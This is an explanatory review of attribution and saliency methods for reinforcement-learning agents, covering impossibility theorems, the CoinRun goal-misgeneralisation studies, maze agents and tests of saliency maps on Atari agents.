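Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether attribution scores can show how a model would behave if an input changed. Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one input each, an input's score depends only on its own function.

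Here are two policies that respond to the brightness of a single pixel, with straight lines between the listed points.

| Brightness | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of policy A | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Output of policy B | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The pixel's brightness is now 0.5. Brightening it raises A's output and lowers B's. With a black baseline, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 0.5 minus the output at 0, which is zero for both policies. A complete method can't distinguish them, because its score depends on the output at black and not on how the output changes near 0.5.

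Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any two local behaviours and any score, there are two models that show those behaviours and both receive that score. The proof requires that the models can vary freely enough away from the present input, as ordinary neural networks can, and that the baseline lies outside the range of changes under study. Suppose a test uses only the scores and, when brightening a pixel raises the output, is guaranteed to detect this at least 80% of the time. For some policy where brightening the pixel lowers the output, the test will then raise a false alarm at least 80% of the time, so its guarantees are no better than those of a weighted coin flip that ignores the policy.

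This is a worst-case result, and a trained policy need not be the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tried to infer from the attribution scores whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance almost everywhere. The gradient and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. The image results are weaker evidence about whole objects because the tests were on single pixels, which usually matter very little.

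Gradient-times-input was not among the methods tested, and the theorem doesn't generally cover it because it is linear but not complete. It gives the two policies above different scores, 0.5 and −0.5. In bias-free ReLU networks it is complete, but those networks can't change slope freely enough for the theorem to apply.

A later result closes most of this gap. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down the set of functions the model could be more than the prediction alone does. They measure the size of this set by its Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well its functions can fit random labels. If the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient at one point is not informative, because the function can bend in any direction just beyond that point. They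 note that many of their negative results also apply to anything computed from the gradient, which would include gradient-times-input. Their analysis covers tabular data, and they leave its consequences for images to future work.

### Questions that still have answers

Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative if the function's slopes and curvature are small. Suppose a pixel's slope is 0.3 and the slope can change by at most 2 per unit of brightness. If the pixel brightens by 0.1, the gradient predicts that the output rises by 0.03, with an error of at most ½ · 2 · 0.1² = 0.01, so the output must rise. A ReLU network gives no such guarantee by itself, because its slopes can change abruptly. Alternatively, whoever supplies the explanation can show that it holds throughout a region around the input.

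Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient always works for sufficiently small changes to the input. The same is true of gradient-times-input for any nonzero pixel, since dividing the score by the pixel value gives the gradient.

For larger changes, they recommend defining the question precisely and running the model many times. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of input, and an auditor wants to know whether changing a pixel by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, n random trials have a 1 − 0.6ⁿ chance of detecting this, which is 92% for five trials. Varying ten pixels together requires about 20,000 trials, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

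That growth makes it impractical to vary pixels freely, but it matters less for position. A ball's column is one variable however many pixels the ball covers, so drawing the ball in every column, as described earlier, still takes little compute.

Scores are even less reliable when they are meant to hold for an agent in general rather than for one trained network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can meet a set of requirements that includes stability and faithfulness to the model. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use the features differently. If a coin always sits beside a wall, one training run might produce an agent that relies on the coin and another might produce one that relies on the wall, and no single ranking describes both.

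## CoinRun: an agent that seemed to want the coin

The earlier example of an agent, a coin and a right-hand wall comes from CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids lava, buzzsaws and moving enemies, and earns its only reward by touching a coin at the far right. In 2020, researchers made attribution maps of a trained agent in which the coin often received positive attribution. A year later, another group moved the coin, and the same agent ran past it.

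### Scoring objects instead of pixels

Jacob Hilton and four co-authors trained the 2020 agent for about 2 billion time steps on randomly generated levels. Its network receives one colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels and has no memory. Five convolutional layers feed into dense layers, which output a value estimate and nine action logits.

The value estimates the probability that the agent will get the coin, discounted by 0.1% for each step it takes. A coin the agent is sure to get is worth 0.98 if it is 20 steps away and 0.905 if it is 100 steps away. An accurate value estimate therefore has to reflect how far away the end of the level is, whatever the policy responds to.

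Hilton's team attributed the value to the outputs of the third convolutional layer. They described gradient times activation as the simple way to do this, but they used integrated gradients because the gradient can change as an activation grows. They integrated in ten steps from a baseline of zero activations.

The layer has 32 channels at each grid position. To get a readable map, the team reduced them to a few features with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table by combining a small number of non-negative patterns. Most of the features were close to single channels. The team gave the features names such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left" after looking at the frames and positions where each responded most strongly, so a label describes only a feature's strongest examples.

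The attribution was concentrated in very few places. In one frame, for which the team had reduced the channels to four features, ten of the roughly 4,000 position-feature pairs carried over 80% of the total absolute attribution. Each pair depends on a 24-by-24-pixel patch, so a high score locates its cause only roughly. Hilton's team suspected that the network recognises objects by small configurations of pixels, which would also explain some of its mistakes. It once mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. If success were certain, that rise would correspond to the coin being 20 steps away instead of 51. In another frame, it mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw, and the value fell from 94% to 85%. Neither mistake lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

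The false coin was next to a wall, as the real coins were, so the episode doesn't show whether something that looks like a coin would raise the value anywhere else.

### A coin feature that also reads speed

The camera keeps the agent at the centre of the screen, so the coin's position on the screen gives its direction and distance from the agent. Because the agent always approached the coin from the left, the coin never appeared in the left half of a frame during normal play.

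A single frame can't show motion, so the game paints two grey squares in the top left corner whose shades indicate the agent's velocity. The first ranges from black at full speed left to white at full speed right, and the second shows vertical velocity in the same way.

The coin feature also responded strongly to the first square when it was white. The network's dense layers can still use position to treat this response as speed in one place and as a coin in the other. But adding up the coin feature's scores over the whole screen mixes the two. Because the feature's meaning depends on its position, a single label for the whole screen is wrong in at least one corner.

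### How the coin and the wall share credit

Most scores had the expected sign, positive for coins and negative for enemies, but some did not. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had a positive score at one position and a negative score next to it. The team's best guess was that this happens when features occur together, because training then doesn't determine how to divide the credit between them.

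In their example, the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, showing a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1 point for each object, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The table adds a third possibility and shows how each possibility would change the estimate if the coin and wall appeared separately.

| Points for coin | Points for wall | Both in view | Coin alone | Wall alone |
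|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the coin and the wall always appear together in training, all three networks predict equally well. Their maps would differ, but each would be correct for its network. A negative score for the wall in the second network wouldn't mean that reaching the wall is bad for the agent, since the wall never appears without the coin.

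### Removing a feature from the network

To test their labels, Hilton's team edited the network's weights so that the next layer no longer received a chosen feature. If the feature is a single channel, this means setting the next layer's weights on that channel to zero. They removed the buzzsaw feature from one copy of the network and the feature for left-moving enemies from another, then ran each network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent failed, grouped by what it hit.

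| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent run into buzzsaws and left its other abilities almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the label was right, and that the policy uses the feature even though the team found it by applying attribution to the value function.

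The last row shows that making buzzsaws invisible raised buzzsaw failures by 31.83 percentage points, while removing the feature raised them by only 12.39, or 39% as much. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Repeating the edit raised that share to at most about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. A map of the main features can identify a real cause of the agent's behaviour and still miss much of what the network uses.

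The two published edits concerned hazards. Removing the coin feature would have tested whether the agent needed to see the coin at all.

### Moving the coin

Varied levels did help the network learn recognisable features. Averaged over two training runs and two raters, the share of features that Hilton's team judged interpretable rose from 20% with 100 training levels to 84% with 100,000. The team warned that these ratings were subjective. An agent trained on 100 levels appeared to have memorised how long each level took, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. This is a reason to be cautious about the maps in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which compares five CoinRun agents trained on only 10 levels. But even 100,000 levels can't separate the coin from the end of the level if the coin is always there.

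Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then put the coin in random places the agents could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for.

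An agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident, so the success rate alone can hide this failure. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that chose at random between moving right, right and up, and right and down. Armstrong and colleagues thought the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards could explain the whole difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

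Making the coin invisible is a better control, because the agent's skills stay the same. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so the coin may have had some effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication in which the reward was nearly identical whether or not the agent could see the coin. That replication averaged ten training runs and used agents with a memory and a different training algorithm, so both results could be right. In either case, something other than the coin mainly guided the agent.

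Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In the replication, agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) rather than maximise average reward. Failing on rare levels with a moved coin hardly lowers the average reward, but it produces large regret on those levels. In grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust to goal misgeneralisation than ordinary training on random levels, though they didn't always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret.

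### What the attribution tools found

Langosco and Koch's group also tested the network that Hilton's team published. On ordinary levels, the network's value maps attributed value to the coin. When the group moved the coin, the agent ran to the end of the level unless it happened to hit the coin on the way.

The group then applied the 2020 attribution tools to levels with moved coins, where the coin generally no longer had a positive score. When they derived new features from these levels, coins appeared in several of them, often mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The network still seemed to respond to coins, but the response depended on the surroundings.

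This attribution evidence is weaker than the evidence from the agent's behaviour. The network had trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the new levels came from a later version without the grey speed squares, so the coin's position was not the only change. The group had also chosen the features to display from the new levels, and might have left out the original coin feature if it still had a small score there.

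Langosco and colleagues computed the gradient of the value with respect to the pixels for one of their own agents. They averaged the gradient over the colour channels and blurred it. They looked mainly at its magnitude because the signs were hard to interpret; buzzsaws, for example, sometimes seemed to raise the value. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they concluded that the coin might still matter somewhat.

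Changing the frames gave a clearer answer. The researchers compared the value estimate on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. This result corresponds to the row in the earlier table with 0 points for the coin and 2 for the wall.

### Why a value map and a policy map can disagree

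The network computes the value estimate and the action probabilities from the same convolutional layers, but through separate outputs. Both groups trained their agents with PPO, which uses the value estimate to help judge actions. Once trained, the agent samples its actions from the probabilities and doesn't use the value estimate.

For example, let coin and wall each be 1 when the object is in view and 0 otherwise, and suppose the network computes

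value = 0.90 + 0.03 · coin + 0.05 · wall

logit for right minus logit for left = 4

With both objects in view, a gradient-times-input map of the value gives the coin 0.03 and the wall 0.05. A map of the difference between the logits is blank, because the preference for going right comes from a bias term. Both maps are correct. Once the coin at the end of the level comes into view, an agent that always runs right will soon reach it, so the coin predicts success even though it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

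Langosco and colleagues showed that the agent's value estimate and its policy had learned different things. They made the end wall permeable, so the agent could walk through it. The value was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. A policy seeking high value would have made the agent stop there or come back, but the agent continued to the right, through the wall, in all 114 cases where it reached it. The value estimate had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to go right. A map of the value could therefore have described the value estimate perfectly and still have been wrong about the policy.

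### Separating the coin from the right-hand end

A map of the policy's own logits also doesn't show whether the agent is pursuing the coin if the map comes only from training frames. In the table, the margin is the logit for right minus the logit for left, and a score is the coin's gradient-times-input contribution to that margin.

| Policy | Score, coin on the right | Margin | Score, coin on the left | Margin |
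|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes towards the coin | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Treats the coin as a sign that right is correct | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In training, the coin is always on the right, so the first two policies have the same scores and margins, although only the first would turn back for a coin it had passed. The third has a different map but behaves the same way.

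An attribution supports the claim that the agent seeks the coin, rather than the right end of the level, only if it explains the margin between moving towards the coin and moving towards the end in frames where the two are in different directions. The coin's contribution must change sign when the coin moves from one side of the agent to the other, and it must be large enough to outweigh the wall and any constant preference for going right. Moving the wall while the coin stays in place should make little difference.

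A constant preference for right is not by itself evidence against the agent seeking the coin, because the coin is off the screen for much of a level and even an agent that goes towards every coin it sees needs a default direction until one appears. The informative frames show the coin on the left and an easy path in both directions. Once the game has drawn these frames, running the policy on them gives the margin directly, and the map is then needed only to show which objects produced it.

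*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses a similar test to define intention. If an agent's reason for running right was to get the coin, its behaviour should change when it is guaranteed the coin anyway. The paper concludes that the standard CoinRun agent did not intend to get the coin, because it kept heading for the end of the level even with the coin directly in front of it.

### Later work on the maze agents

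Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) found the same bias in a maze agent, even when the maze had no goal, and used saliency and feature maps to visualise it.

Researchers have since studied the internals of a pretrained policy from the Langosco paper. In work collected in *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023), they identified channels that respond to the cheese and redirected the agent by changing them. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines another candidate, channel 121 of the last convolutional layer. Its total activation was about 36 in two of eight example mazes and between 1.4 and 10.4 in the others, and it was high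 when the path to the cheese led up. A network can thus carry information about where the goal is even if the agent does not reliably go there, so finding a goal detector is not enough to show what the agent pursues.

A feature's label can also be wrong because one channel responds to several objects. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarises a master's thesis on an agent that collects a blue, a green and a red key before reaching a gem. The thesis used a smaller network modelled on the one from 2020. The same channels responded to all four objects but at different strengths, so a high score in one channel wouldn't identify the object.

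The thesis also separated content from position by intervening on the activations. Without intervention, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time in a cross-shaped maze without locks. Setting the activations in one arm to zero made the agent avoid that arm whichever object was there, although nothing blocked the way. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. The results come from one small network in one game.

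Other studies varied only what the goal looked like. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of this task. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one colour channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. The CoinRun value maps can't show this because they are averaged over the colour channels.

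In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects with particular colours and shapes, most of them in two stages with a different goal in each. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the earlier result, so the preference depends on details of the task and training. The agents' choices were fairly consistent: scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often for 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

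Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that the second goal didn't have. If the old goal never appears in the second stage, a gradient-times-input map of those frames can't score it, because none of the pixels belong to it. The preference becomes visible only when someone puts the old object back into the maze.

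## Tests of saliency maps on Atari agents

A saliency map is any picture of which parts of an input matter to a network. The published tests on Atari agents cover the plain gradient, maps made by blurring or masking parts of the frame, and relevance propagation, but few cover gradient-times-input. The tests are still useful here because they compare maps with something the researchers knew independently, either a cue they had planted or the agent's response when they changed the game.

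### Blurred patches and planted hints

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues judged gradient maps to be of generally poor quality. They pointed out that the gradient gives the tiny change to the pixels that would raise an output fastest, and this change usually looks like nothing that happens in a game. They blurred a small patch of the frame instead and measured how far the logits moved:

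edited frame = frame · (1 − M) + blurred frame · M

score = ½ · Σ (logit before − logit after)², summed over all actions

The mask M is strongest at the centre of the patch and fades over about five pixels. The patch moved in steps of five pixels across an 80-by-80 frame, so each map took 256 reruns of the network.

Blurring handles some cases that the product misses, such as a gap in a row of bricks, which can get a score because the blur spreads brightness into it from the bricks. But an even blur spreads an object equally to both sides, so it can miss a dependence on position. Blurring the one-pixel sprite in column 3 to (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0) leaves the outputs of the rising, flat, falling and centred policies unchanged. A deep network is not linear and would normally respond somewhat, but the score still doesn't show which way the output would change if the sprite moved.

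To check the method, Greydanus and colleagues built agents that relied on a known cue. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, one for each action, and lit the pixel for the action to which an expert agent gave the highest probability. They then trained a network to predict the expert's policy. They trained control agents the same way, but with random values in the hint pixels. After training, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

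The blur maps differed clearly between the two kinds of agent in all three games. This is good evidence that the maps do more than copy bright shapes from the frame. Both kinds of agent had hint pixels on the screen, so a map that only copied shapes would have highlighted the pixels for both.

However, the test used known content at a known place, and the maps only had to show that the agent used that strip of the screen. Position is also part of the hint, since the action depends on which pixel is lit. If each action's logit were three times the brightness of its own hint pixel, gradient-times-input would give the lit pixel a score of 3 for its action and every dark hint pixel a score of 0. This map would pass the test, but it would not show that lighting a different pixel instead would change the agent's choice.

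Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout. Without saliency maps, 35.5% of the students correctly thought the control agent had the more robust strategy, and 48.4% chose the hint reader. With maps, 58.1% chose the control agent and 25.8% the hint reader. The maps helped, but about four in ten students still did not choose correctly.

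### Gradient maps as a debugging aid

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, took a more favourable view of gradient methods. They compared six methods on Breakout and Seaquest agents, and the maps helped them find real programming errors.

One of Rosynski and colleagues' agents computed its action values through two branches, one for the value of the situation and one for the advantage of each action. Its rewards looked fine, with scores above 3,000 points in Seaquest, but the maps for the value branch were strong and chaotic, and only the advantage branch seemed to be learning. They traced this to a wrongly connected layer and an error where the branches merged. Another agent's map was blank because no gradient reached the input from the output. Maps computed layer by layer showed that the first three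 layers had learned something and the later ones had not. The agent began to learn after they replaced the faulty layers.

Most of these successes came from guided backpropagation. Rosynski and colleagues found the plain gradient very noisy and "only very poorly suited" to debugging, which agrees with the earlier complaint. They also used a variant of Grad-CAM, a method that weights each channel of a convolutional layer by its average gradient. The variant gave readable maps after 325 episodes of training, whereas the rewards showed no learning until about 1,500 episodes.

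They argue that the criticism that guided backpropagation acts as an edge detector does not seem to apply to game agents, partly because better-trained agents had more pronounced maps. Randomising a trained agent's weights and recomputing its maps would give stronger evidence, since agents at different stages of training differ in many ways.

A saliency map can also help with debugging even if it doesn't explain the agent's actions. For example, a blank map can show that a layer is disconnected without showing why the agent goes left. Rosynski and colleagues found no visible relationship between the action and the highlighted objects in their Grad-CAM maps, such as extra emphasis on a fish that the agent was about to avoid or attack.

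### What researchers inferred from maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps of game agents. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. In all 46, the researchers interpreted a bright area as something the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three claims had additional experimental support.

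Two of the three came from researchers who changed the game. In one, they put an extra pellet beside a path that a Ms. Pacman agent had followed in training. The agent ignored it and continued along its usual path, which supported the claim that it had memorised positions.

Other claims were harder to test. One paper claimed that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would refute this. The survey also includes a claim by Greydanus and colleagues that a Pong agent attended to its own paddle and little else, not even the ball. They took this as evidence that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves. But they blurred only the latest frame, and the agent had a memory, so a low score for the ball could also mean that the agent already had enough information about it from earlier frames.

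Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in three parts: which object is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour results. An experimenter can then change the object and check the rest of the claim. They distinguish between three kinds of change:

- A distortion changes pixels but not the state of the game. Blurring a patch is an example.
- A semantics-preserving change alters the game state but keeps the relationship under study, as when someone mirrors the whole Breakout screen.
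- A "fat-hand" change also alters something else that matters. Moving the player to a new place, for instance, changes its distance from every enemy.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen ran their own tests in ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games that lets the experimenter set the game state directly. They trained A2C agents on Breakout and Amidar and made three kinds of map: the gradient, the blur method, and object maps, which show how the output changes when an object is painted over in the background colour.

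### Mirrored bricks

In one Breakout frame, the blur map was bright around a tunnel, a gap that lets the ball get behind the wall of bricks. This seemed to support the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If the agent could do this in general, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when the tunnel moved.

Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks from left to right, then mirrored the ball and paddle as well. The bright area of the saliency map did not move with the tunnel in either case. When they slid the bricks sideways in small steps, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left did not remove this asymmetry. They concluded that saliency depended heavily on location.

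This shows that we can't infer a general skill from one bright tunnel, but there are two possible explanations. The agent might use tunnels only on one side, which is possible because its dense layer has separate weights for every location. The maps would then be right, and the general claim about tunnels would be wrong. Alternatively, the agent might aim at tunnels anywhere, in which case the maps would be wrong. The experiment only compared maps with each other, so it can't tell us which explanation is correct. To find out, researchers would have to record where the agent sends the ball after the bricks move.

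### False scores in Amidar

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent was using the score to guide its route, since the game is deterministic and a given score might reliably indicate how far along the route the agent was.

They changed the displayed score in four ways and ran 50 samples of each for the first 1,000 time steps. At each time step, they compared how much the reward differed from ordinary play with how much the saliency of the score did. If the maps tracked how the agent used the score, these two differences should have been closely related. The table gives the correlations.

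| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not reported |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counts down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four changes altered the reward over time, usually because the agent died early. The maps therefore correctly marked the score display as important. But the saliency of the score stayed close to its usual pattern whether a change hurt the agent's performance a lot or a little, so the maps did not show how the agent used the score.

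The paper's text describes all but one of the object-map correlations as insignificant, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The correlations are weak either way, since even the highest, 0.286, corresponds to only about 8% of the variation.

The false scores also produced frames that cannot occur in normal play, such as a half-cleared board with a score of 0. Some of the early deaths could therefore have come from this mismatch rather than from the agent losing the score as a guide.

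### Enemies near and far

Atrey and colleagues also noticed that enemies seemed brighter on the maps when close to the player, which suggests that the agent watches for nearby enemies. To test this, they measured each enemy's saliency and distance from the player over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer or further away and recomputed the maps.

With object maps, the effect of distance was close to zero both in ordinary play and when the experimenters moved the enemies themselves. With blur maps, saliency rose as enemies came closer in ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. (The paper describes this as a lack of correlation, but all five p-values are below one in a hundred million.) When the experimenters moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one enemy had a p-value as low as 0.01. Something else that varies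 during play, such as where on the board the encounters happen, may have produced most of the pattern seen in ordinary play.

That result is about the maps, and the agent may still avoid nearby enemies. A test of this would compare the agent's actions or logits when an enemy is close and when the same enemy is further away.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. Their experiments support this for one type of agent, two games and three saliency methods, which did not include gradient-times-input. However, the gradient maps did no better than the others in the enemy test, and multiplying the gradients by pixel brightness, as gradient-times-input does, would not add the missing information about distance.

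### Scoring the chosen action

The blur score adds up changes in every logit, so it can be large even when the policy doesn't change. In an agent with two actions, blurring one patch might change the logits from (2, 0) to (3, 1), which leaves the action probabilities the same. Blurring another patch might change them to (2.5, −0.5), which changes the probabilities but gets a lower score.

| Patch | Logits after blurring | Blur score | Probability of the first action |
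|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | none | 0.881 |
| First | (3, 1) | 1 | 0.881 |
| Second | (2.5, −0.5) | 0.25 | 0.953 |

The first patch scores four times as high although it has no effect on the agent's choice. This is the same problem that arises when a function is added to every logit, even though this method uses no gradients. Squaring the changes also hides whether a patch counted for or against the action.

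Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, proposed a perturbation method meant to be specific to the action being explained and to highlight only the features relevant to it. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared several perturbation methods. Their comparison can help someone choose among these methods, but it does not rank gradient-times-input.

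Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, built an attention layer into agents for six games and compared its maps with where human players looked. The maps matched human gaze much better than chance, but this doesn't show that they describe the agents correctly. If an agent ignores a ball that people watch, an incorrect map that highlights the ball would match human gaze better than a correct map would.

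### Attention during training

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first released in November 2025, is the most thorough recent study and compares maps with behaviour at many points in training. Beylier, Selder and colleagues summed the scores within each object and calculated each object's share, using the same 50 observations throughout. Because the frames never changed, any change in the shares had to come from the network's weights, not from outlines in the picture.

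Ten agents were trained with each of four algorithms on four Atari games. A2C and PPO learn a policy directly, while DQN and QR-DQN (a version that predicts a distribution of future rewards) learn action values. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the attention in the DQN and QR-DQN agents and about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents, even where the scores were similar.

Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The reward of the DQN and QR-DQN agents fell almost to zero, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above it made no measurable difference to any of the agents. The earlier claims lacked this kind of evidence, in which the maps indicated which agents should fail and a change to the game confirmed it.

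A further experiment varied the size of the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which the value-based agents learn. DQN agents with smaller buffers gave less attention to the bricks and coped better when the bricks changed colour. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

They made their main maps with a version of relevance propagation that does not match gradient-times-input. In the first layer, their rule divides the credit according to the squares of the weights, regardless of pixel brightness, so a black pixel can get a nonzero score. They repeated the main comparisons with the gradient, SmoothGrad and the blur method. All three showed the same preference for bricks in the value-based agents and the same differences between algorithms.

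The methods disagreed about how much credit each object should get. SmoothGrad assigned more credit to the bricks than the other methods did in A2C and PPO agents. In a custom version of Pong, the gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps each put more than 60% of their total on the background, far more than relevance propagation did. Doubling the size of the ball also raised its share, even in an untrained network. Agreement between methods is therefore better evidence for a comparison between two agents on the same frames than for a claim that an agent gives 60% of its attention to bricks.

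The brick test changed only the colour of the bricks and left them in place, so it doesn't show how the agents use position. In the custom Pong game, some agents played with two balls, only one of which affected the score, and gave that ball more attention. In tests where they could reach only one of the two, they also hit the scoring ball more often. The balls were light grey and yellow, but the program converted the frames to greyscale, where the usual formula gives them similar brightnesses of about 236 and 226 out of 255. The opponent's paddle always followed the height of the scoring ball, so an agent could identify that ball by comparing its position with the paddle's. Separate shares for the ball and the paddle would not reveal this. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that their object labels can obscure relationships such as distances.

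### How deletion and insertion tests mislead

Researchers often test saliency maps by deletion. They replace the parts of an input with a neutral value, starting with the highest-scoring, and plot how the output falls. A steeper fall gives a smaller area under the curve, which they take as a sign of a better map. An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so a larger area is better.

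The result depends on the neutral value. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) showed this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* with a transformer that classifies breast scans. A transformer divides a picture into patches and exchanges information between them through attention, so blocking the attention to a patch leaves it out entirely. The table compares this with painting patches a black far below any value in the scans, and with painting them in the scan's darkest value. Lower numbers are better.

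| Order of deletion | Extreme black | Scan's darkest value | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Under extreme black, the maps look hardly better than a random order, probably because such patches disrupt the network wherever they are. A tester who used only this replacement would conclude that HiResCAM was useless. HiResCAM multiplies each hidden activation by its gradient, so it is closely related to gradient times activation. The other two replacements clearly separate the maps from random order. The best two methods also swap ranks between the first two columns, but their confidence intervals overlap, so that reversal is weaker evidence.

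The results also depended on which output the map explained. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM maps over all three diagnoses, the deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. A deletion test on a policy should likewise measure the same output that the map explains, such as the margin between two actions.

These numbers come from one medical network of moderate accuracy, so the ranking may not carry over to games. The dependence on the replacement value should carry over, because the convolutional networks in most Atari agents have no attention to block, so the tester has to replace the removed pixels with some other value. Replacing them with black also favours gradient-times-input, whose baseline is black.

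Even with a well-chosen replacement for the deleted pixels, a deletion test doesn't measure how a policy responds to the sprite's position. The rising, flat and falling policies have the same map, and deleting the sprite lowers each policy's output from 2 to 0. Their deletion curves are identical and look perfect, but the policies respond differently when the sprite moves.

### Recolour, move, remove

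A reader with a trained agent and an editable game can test all three properties separately. The procedure uses the difference between two logits as the output and requires saving the state of the game, along with the agent's memory if it has one. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes work poorly on agents with memory, so every trial should start from the same saved state.

1. Compute the gradient, the gradient-times-input map and the position derivative for the original observation.
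2. Change the object's brightness slightly without moving it, and rerun the policy.
3. Restore the original, then move the object one pixel with its colour unchanged. Repeat with larger moves in both directions.
4. Restore the original again and remove the object, letting the game draw whatever is behind it.
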